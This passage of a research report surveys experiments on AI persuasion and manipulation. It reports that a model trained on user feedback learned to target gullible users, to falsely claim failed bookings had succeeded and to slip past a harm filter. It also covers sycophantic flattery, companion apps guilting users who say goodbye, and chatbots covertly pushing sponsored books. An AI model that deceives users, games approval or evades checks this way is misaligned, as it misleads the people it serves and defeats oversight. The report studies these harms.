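| Change in support for a hypothetical ballot proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support for the ballot proposal was too small to distinguish from chance. The same models were very persuasive on this subject in the open conversation, so the researchers looked for other reasons why the hidden campaign had so little effect.

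One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. But this explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for the people who never received the message raises the estimate to only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

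The messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. This fits the British finding that conversations full of information persuade best. A hidden persuader would find it hard to say more, because a long argument about basic income in reply to a question about a household budget would look suspicious.

In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media while the assistant quietly presented it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people are already discussing the subject at length.

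Rosenberg also predicted that users would not notice the persuasion. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than others to say the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 points on a five-point scale). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which Velez and colleagues see as a commercial risk for any company that tries such a campaign. But the difference in noticing is small, which suggests that most people noticed little or nothing. Noticing may not fully protect people either, since the open conversation was obviously persuasive and still worked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment, found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent does make it less persuasive.

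The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and participants knew they were in a study. These conditions probably produced more openings than ordinary use would. On the other hand, a company could train its model to persuade instead of relying on a cautious system prompt, and it could choose a subject its users already ask about.

### Voices, faces and longer relationships

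*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) is the most direct test of Rosenberg's idea that an agent could sense a user's reactions. Its chatbot adapted to users' physiological signals without telling them, which made the odds of a user moving towards the chatbot's position 3.2 times as high. If half the users would have moved anyway, that would raise the share to 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 87%. The experiment had only 96 conversations. Its result is a reason to run a larger trial, but it is not yet evidence that an agent could do the same through a phone's camera or microphone.

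Most experiments with speech have not tested what an agent gains by reading the user's voice, and the following three results don't show it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a model persuaded 24 people who spoke to it aloud, but software turned their speech into text first, so the model could not hear hesitation or annoyance. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also found that spoken conversations with a model changed opinions. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) examined the agent's own voice, and some participants said its tone mattered more to their choices than its words. The experiments with text can't show what an agent gains by reading the user's face.

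The value of adjusting to a user's words also remains unclear, because none of these experiments compared a conversation with fixed arguments of the same length and number of facts.

The longest of these trials lasted eight weeks, and its weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile from a survey, and some had neither. Repeated use affected people's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their opinion of its competence more than personalization did, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The trial did not test whether a chatbot could use its relationship with a user to change their politics or spending. It was also short, since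 people might use an assistant with persistent memory for years.

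## Manipulation learned from user approval and engagement

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model which opinion or choice to promote. A model can also learn to manipulate people without being told to, because developers use approval as a reward in training. Besides paying raters to compare replies, a company can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from its users for free. If a reply earns a thumbs-up by telling someone what they want to hear, training makes similar replies more likely, whether or not they are true or good for that person.

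### Why easily swayed users get different replies

Suppose people ask an agent whether to quit their jobs on an impulse. The agent can point out the risks or praise their courage. Of every 100 users, 98 are independent and mostly value candour, and two are easily swayed and mostly value praise. These invented numbers give the chance of a thumbs-up:

| Reply | Independent user | Easily swayed user |
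|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 30% |
| Flattering | 30% | 90% |

If the agent is candid with everyone, its average reward is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790. If it flatters everyone, the average falls to 0.312. If it is candid with independent users and flatters the other 2%, the average is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802, the highest available.

In general, if $p$ is the share of easily swayed users,

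$$\text{average reward} = (1-p)\, r_{\text{independent}} + p\, r_{\text{swayed}}$$

where each $r$ is the chance of a thumbs-up from that kind of user. An agent that can tell the users apart can choose its reply to each kind separately, so flattering the easily swayed ones pays however few they are. A small $p$ gives the training fewer examples to learn from, but they all favour flattery.

An agent that can't tell easily swayed users from independent ones has to treat everyone alike. With these numbers, flattery would score best only if more than 45% of users were easily swayed. A specific enough clue about the user changes this. Suppose 90% of easily swayed users write something like "I always do what you tell me", and 1% of independent users do too. About 65% of the people who write it are easily swayed, so the agent scores best by flattering all of them. If 10% of independent users wrote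 it, the share would be only about 16%, and candour would still score best.

In the British persuasion experiments, facts about a user made arguments only slightly more effective. Here, the agent uses such facts to identify which users it can manipulate to its advantage.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such a strategy in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developers had trained to be safe and which rarely behaved badly. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then used the new version to generate more conversations.

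They chose four situations in which bad behaviour could earn approval:

| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| Someone wants a ticket, but the booking software fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the person out of the trip |
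| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience of having tried it | To leave out the risks |
| Someone asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Nobody had told the model to lie about bookings, and the simulated user could not see that the software had failed.

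In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users independent, so that they rewarded good advice. Each conversation came with a short background description, which implied that easily swayed users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't reveal who was gullible, so some consistent difference between the two groups was enough.

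One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were a poor guide anyway, because a model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original.

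The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked in every situation. In the booking conversations, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather, which is harder to recognize as deception. In the therapy conversations, borderline examples that the judge had let through taught the model to give harmful advice.

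Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment shows that training can produce such a strategy if users reward it, but not how often real users do. The researchers designed the simulated users' preferences, and they concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. The models were also small; the largest had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater. An assistant with persistent memory can have a lot of information about the individual user.

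### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) provides some evidence on real users. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them. They looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe potential for the other two harms was no more common.

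In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed stories of persecution, and users then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most of them went on believing the stories, so they had no reason to click thumbs-down. Others almost immediately regretted sending romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, but a rating given before they sent the message couldn't reflect that regret.

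This supports the idea that approval can reward harmful replies, but it doesn't show that thumbs-up clicks caused Claude's behaviour. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The software could usually detect only the potential for harm.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* addresses the step from approval to behaviour. Sycophancy is the research term for excessive agreement or flattery, and RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is a mathematical analysis of how a bias in people's comparisons enters the reward model and then grows in training. In a simplified case, all agreeing replies get one score from the reward model and all others get a score that is lower by $g$. Training then gives

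$$\text{odds of agreeing afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times e^{g/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. A gap of 0.4 means that raters prefer the agreeing reply about 60% of the time. If the model agreed half the time before training, it agrees 60% of the time afterwards when $\beta$ is 1, but 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.2. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model.

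The paper proposes a correction that prevents training from increasing agreement with a user's stated opinion while otherwise changing the result as little as possible, so it would not obviously stop a model from lying about a booking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions, such as the same tiring shifts, may share a bias that checking their agreement with one another would not reveal.

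Rewarding truth or wellbeing instead of approval also has problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training for truthful answers can accidentally reward subtler deception, and training for wellbeing requires developers to weigh what users want now against what they would want on reflection.

### ChatGPT's over-agreeable update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

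OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

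Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery before release, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

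The explanation fits the theory, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and released several changes together, so how much the clicks contributed remains uncertain. The update also came closer to flattering everyone than to targeting particular users, which is probably why the problem was obvious within days. A model that flattered only 2% of users would have been much harder to notice, and a trial that measured average approval would have favoured it.

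### How much assistants flatter now

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) measured flattery in four assistants, through both their consumer apps and their developer APIs. Klem and Peters took stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In 1,000 of these, the forum had blamed the person asking. GPT-4o judged whether each assistant's reply validated that person, softened its criticism or accepted their description of events. For another 1,000 conflicts, the researchers told the story once from each side and counted how often the assistant cleared both people of blame.

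| Model | Flattering results through an API | Flattering results in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures combine all four measures, and softened criticism may just be tact, so ChatGPT's figure of about four in five may overstate how often it misleads people. Telling both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault is a better sign of a problem, because the two verdicts contradict each other. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of conflicts through its API but only 43.0% in its app.

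The apps may flatter more because their system prompts ask for warmth, but the experiment couldn't identify the cause. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies of flattery mainly used APIs, so those studies may understate how much flattery most people encounter.

However, flattery doesn't seem to be increasing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 requests for advice to 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, but this imbalance has not trended upward since 2024.

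### Whether flattery changes what people do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that did not flatter them. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again.

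Conlon and Schwardmann found a more reassuring result with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who chatted than among those who didn't. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the gap would grow.

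The researchers' explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful facts and objections, and that people who expect flattery discount it. A version instructed to flatter more brought people together less, so the flattery had an effect, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chat did.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with extra flattery, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with none. People may like about as much flattery as commercial assistants already provide.

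Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their results don't show that an ordinary assistant makes people more stubborn than no advice would. The subject of the conversation may also matter, because an assistant can supply facts about an investment but gets only one side's account of a quarrel. Both studies mainly report averages, so they could miss serious harm to a small group like the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

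### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

Some apps offer friendship or romance rather than help with tasks. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so the companies behind them have a reason to keep users talking as well as to please them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user says goodbye.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with an AI companion, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times with each of six popular apps and classified a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, or 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from these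 five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers designed a companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
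| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed after the hint out of curiosity, not enjoyment. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if to spare the companion's feelings. In a further experiment, such replies from the companion also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may prolong conversations slightly but lose customers.

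These replies needed no knowledge of the user. Each was the same sentence for everyone and worked because of its timing.

The audit can't show why the commercial apps replied as they did. A company may have trained its model to prolong conversations or asked for clinginess in the system prompt, or the model may have imitated romantic fiction. Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way, but one app isn't enough to establish that the others' business models are the cause.

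### Loneliness and the lawsuits against Character.AI

Companions can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one data set from that research, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is a short time, and this companion was not one of the commercial apps from the audit.

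A longer trial, reported by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in March 2025, was less encouraging. Among almost 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse, and the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

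The most serious allegations concern Character.AI, which lets people talk to millions of invented characters. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families have sued the company, claiming their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with one teenager's family, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

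Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Dupré (2026) also points to its trouble earning revenue. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property. The service stayed open while the company looked for a buyer, and in early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

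## Advertising and selling inside conversations

Companion apps make money when people keep talking to them. An assistant that recommends products can also make money from what people buy afterwards. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that about 23% of US consumers bought something with the help of AI in December 2025.

### One voice for the answer and the sale

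Suppose the person planning dinner for four uses a search engine. The page shows a restaurant's advertisement at the top, marked "Sponsored", with ordinary results and reviews underneath. The restaurant paid for its position but didn't choose the other results or write their descriptions. The user can scroll past the advertisement or block it with software. Even with this separation, many people have trouble telling advertisements from search results.

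When a user asks a conversational agent to suggest a restaurant, the agent interprets the request, chooses which restaurants to mention and describes each one. If a restaurant could pay to influence these steps, the agent might call the sponsor cosy and its rival noisy, or never mention the rival. If the user had mentioned an 80-year-old guest, the agent could also present the sponsor as the quiet choice. It could do all this without saying anything false. The user would have no separate advert to skip and no way of seeing what the agent would have recommended without the payment.

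A company can instead put a labelled advertisement beside the agent's answer without changing the answer. ChatGPT's advertisements work this way, according to OpenAI. An experiment with e-books suggests that it matters a great deal whether a sponsor pays for a position or for the agent's arguments.

### Choosing an e-book

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles costing between $2.99 and $10, and participants expected to receive the one they picked. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). Two of the researchers had also worked on the GPT-4 debates.

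The software secretly treated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored. It picked them at random from the titles that matched the reader's request, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| Version | What the software did | Readers who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten | 22.4% |
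| Listing chatbot | Showed five books, sponsored one first, with the catalogue's descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuading chatbot | Wrote descriptions that pushed the sponsored book, and hid the sponsorship | 61.2% |
| Labelled chatbot | Pushed the sponsored book, but with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand | 55.5% |
| Subtle chatbot | Pushed the sponsored book while trying not to arouse suspicion | 40.7% |

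The model's arguments for a sponsored book had much more effect than the chat format alone. The chatbot that only listed books led 4.4 percentage points more readers to a sponsored book than the search page did, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot that argued for the sponsored book added another 34.4 points.

The experiment can't show how much the conversation itself helped the model persuade people, because it didn't include a search page with equally slanted descriptions. Such a page might have sold nearly as many sponsored books. The political experiments also lacked a comparison of this kind.

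The result did not depend on a single model. With the persuading chatbot, the share of readers who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in that version, and the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How the models sold the books

The researchers identified 11 sales tactics and used three other language models to check every description for them. They counted a tactic only if all three models detected it.

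The persuading chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms. It was 65 percentage points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes than a non-sponsored one, and its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. It made impressive claims that could not be confirmed from the catalogue, such as a book's cultural importance, but seldom stated outright falsehoods.

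The chatbot did much of its selling by making the alternatives look worse. It attached warnings or lukewarm remarks to other books far more often than to sponsored ones, or gave the others only a flat phrase. For example, it might tell a reader who asked for a slow-burning mystery that the sponsored novel was exactly that, and that another was "a crime story" whose pacing some people find uneven.

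Conversations that used these tactics ended in a sponsored choice more often than conversations that treated all the books alike. The difference was 20.9 percentage points when the model attached warnings to every rival and never to the sponsored book, 18.9 points when it used flat descriptions, and 11.8 points when it connected the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose which tactics to use. A reader who was already interested in the sponsored book may have given the model more material for these tactics.

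The personalization in these conversations came from what readers said while shopping, and the system prompts included no profile of them. Someone shopping for a mystery, for example, will usually say so. People also supplied the useful facts themselves in the conversations about conspiracy theories.

The subtle chatbot was less persuasive than the persuading chatbot largely because it promoted sponsored books less strongly. Its system prompt called for descriptions of similar length, and, relative to the other books, it connected sponsored books to readers' tastes about half as often as the persuading chatbot did. The measured differences in tactics and style statistically accounted for more than 90% of the gap in persuasiveness. The subtle chatbot still led readers to sponsored books much more often than the listing chatbot did.

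### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the software had favoured. The detection score is the share of each person's picks that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Noticed any bias | Correct picks among those who did | Detection score |
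|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Listing chatbot | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The persuading chatbot's score is roughly the first figure times the second (0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179). It is low mainly because few people suspected anything. Those who did usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting.

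This is better evidence than the eight-week political campaign for Rosenberg's claim that users will not notice the influence, because here it was strong and most people still missed it. The persuading chatbot's system prompt even encouraged it to be explicit. People expect a good bookseller to have opinions, so it is hard to tell a chatbot that pushes one book in every five from one that makes sincere recommendations.

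### What the labels did

Participants who used the labelled chatbot read before shopping that it would promote some of the books, and each sponsored book carried a visible label. More than half of these participants still chose a sponsored book.

The share was 5.7 points lower than without the protections, but the difference was not statistically significant. The protections could still have had a moderate effect that this experiment was too small to establish, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed slightly. But even a fall of 15 points would have left the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than the listing one.

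The detection score of 35.1% may understate how many readers noticed the labels, because the question asked about bias. Someone who saw a "Sponsored" label might reasonably have thought that an openly labelled promotion was not biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. A label on the sponsored mystery also doesn't disclose that the warning about a rival's uneven pacing is part of the sales pitch.

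When products were labeled as sponsored, the model sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. By contrast, in the British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. A warning that the agent is trying to change someone's mind may work better than a label that describes only the product.

### The book or a dollar

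To find out whether people valued their choices, the researchers then offered each participant $1 instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version they had used, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants who had used a persuading chatbot were also about as confident as the others that the book suited them.

Salvi and colleagues infer that the models created real conviction. The result is evidence against the idea that people clicked on the sponsored book just to please the chatbot. But in every version, most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have cared much which book they chose, which would have made their choices easier to redirect. The sponsored books were also as suitable as the rest, so people lost little by choosing them. A real sponsor might be selling something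 worse or more expensive.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the dollar again. The share of people keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points among those who had used search, a drop that could be due to chance, and by 3.2 points among those who had used the listing chatbot. It fell by about five points with each of the three chatbots that argued for sponsored books. With the persuading chatbot, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five who had taken the dollar now chose the book.

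Most people therefore kept their choice even when they knew what had led them to it. Users of the labelled chatbot changed their minds as often as the others, although they had known about the promotion from the start. They may have been reacting to the explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

The experiment also covered only books, which are cheap, and each person shopped once, in a session that typically took about 11 minutes including the surveys. Someone buying a car would have more reason to check the advice. The researchers had asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. A customer who used the same assistant for months might come to trust it more or grow suspicious of it. Two of the three prompts stated that participants had consented to deception, which a shop's customers have not. Because the models were following instructions to promote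 the books, the experiment shows what such an agent can do for a sponsor rather than how assistants behave now.

### Advertisements beside ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI, which once described advertising as a last resort, began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was then available in 89 countries.

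ChatGPT shows advertisements to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users see one advertisement at a time, clearly labelled and placed below an answer. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format with several pictures, which the company has also been testing. These advertisements appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready. People on the free plan can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages and features.

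The software chooses an advertisement based on the subject and purpose of the current conversation, the advertisement's text, and the advertiser's hints about suitable contexts. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns, and advertisers then compete in an auction. The ability to use earlier turns, which lets an agent understand "make it eight", therefore also helps it match people with advertisers.

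If a user has turned on personalized advertising and the use of past chats and memory, ChatGPT may also use those chats and memories to choose advertisements, along with which advertisements the user has clicked or hidden. Without personalization, it uses only the current conversation and basic facts such as the user's language and general location. Personalized advertisements were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

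A simplified auction shows why a stored fact is worth money. Online advertising systems commonly rank advertisers by

$$\text{expected payment} = \text{bid per click} \times P(\text{click})$$

Suppose a user asks for ideas for a free weekend, and a hotel and a maker of walking boots each bid $1 per click. If the chance of a click is 2% for the hotel and 1% for the boots, the hotel wins because its expected payment is 2 cents, compared with 1 cent for the boot maker. Now suppose ChatGPT has a saved memory that the user goes hiking in Wales, and this raises the chance of a click on the boots to 3%. The boot maker then wins with the same bid and advertisement.

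OpenAI says it ranks ads by relevance, bids and other factors. In February it mentioned only relevance, in a passage quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026).

In this example, memory affects who sees the advertisement, not how persuasive it is. A company could profit from using personal facts this way even if they barely strengthened an argument, as in the large British experiments. But the two uses may be converging. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adapts the wording of advertisements to the conversation.

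### OpenAI's promises about answers

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that they run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter what ChatGPT writes. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its answer unless the user shares it to ask about it. If the separation works as described, a company can't get ChatGPT to praise its product by buying an advertisement.

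Advertisers don't see users' conversations or memories. They receive totals, such as views and clicks, and any messages that users choose to send them. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and doesn't accept political advertising.

Battelle found the first advertisements harmless enough but expected later ones to make Instagram look tame. He pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, and the company did so seven months later.

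OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI* on September 16, 2026. When a user clicks certain advertisements, they open a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. The user can ask the agent about a product's specifications or how to use the product, then continue to the company's website. 최 reports that some US advertisers are taking part, that the conversation is clearly labeled as advertising, and that OpenAI keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

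This is close to what Rosenberg proposed in a patent application in the 2000s and now wants to outlaw. It also resembles the labelled chatbot in the e-book experiment, except that the chatbot appeared to advise readers on every book while favouring some of them. A boot maker's agent speaks for one company, and users reach it by clicking on that company's advertisement. People may find it easier to discount what an obvious salesperson tells them. But someone who has just been getting help from ChatGPT may carry some of their trust in it into a similar-looking conversation with the agent. The e-book experiment tested neither possibility.

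### Alexa for Shopping

Unlike ChatGPT, which sends buyers elsewhere, Amazon has its own online store. On May 13, 2026, it combined Rufus, the store's assistant, with Alexa+ under the name Alexa for Shopping. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). The new assistant is available to US customers in the Amazon app, on the website and on Echo devices. They need neither an Echo nor a Prime membership to use it, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

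The merger lets Amazon use what customers tell Alexa at home to inform their shopping, and their browsing and purchases to inform Alexa elsewhere, according to an announcement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Someone who mentions a new puppy to a kitchen speaker could then see dog food among the store's suggestions. Amazon already used commands to the older Alexa to label customers for advertising. Now the assistant that answers their product questions can also use what they say.

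Amazon says the assistant tailors its answers to each customer's shopping activity and the conversation. GeekWire reports that it can also watch prices and buy products automatically. An automatic purchase can save customers money on something they have already chosen, but it also removes the checkout step, where they might have compared it with something else.

The top suggestion could be valuable to a sponsor, especially when the assistant answers aloud. A spoken answer can comfortably include only two or three products, while a web page can show a dozen at once.

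### Paid persuasion within an answer

Sponsored Agents are the closest documented case of paid persuasion by a conversational agent in a deployed product. They are openly labelled and separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The persuading chatbot in the e-book experiment secretly favoured sponsors while appearing to give neutral advice, but researchers built it for a test.

Company statements are not enough to show whether any deployed assistant secretly does the same. A customer sees one conversation but not the system prompt behind it, and in the e-book experiment more than three-quarters of the persuading chatbot's users noticed no bias.

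Researchers could look for such influence by comparing many conversations, for example by asking an assistant the same questions about walking boots hundreds of times before and after a manufacturer starts advertising, and counting how often it recommends that brand. They would also have to track brands that didn't advertise, since a model update or new reviews could change the recommendations too. And they would have to examine how the assistant describes rival brands, because the models in the e-book experiment did much of their selling through their descriptions of the alternatives.

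## Laws, company rules and tests for conversational agents

An online shop in the European Union that secretly used the persuasive chatbot from the e-book experiment could well break consumer law. It probably wouldn't break the EU's ban on manipulative AI, because the ban covers only manipulation likely to cause serious harm, and choosing the wrong book rarely does. Other rules cover chatbots that pass for people, software that detects emotions, stored personal data and AI companions for children. Many of these rules are new, so the best evidence on whether they can work comes from experiments rather than enforcement.

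### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
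2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
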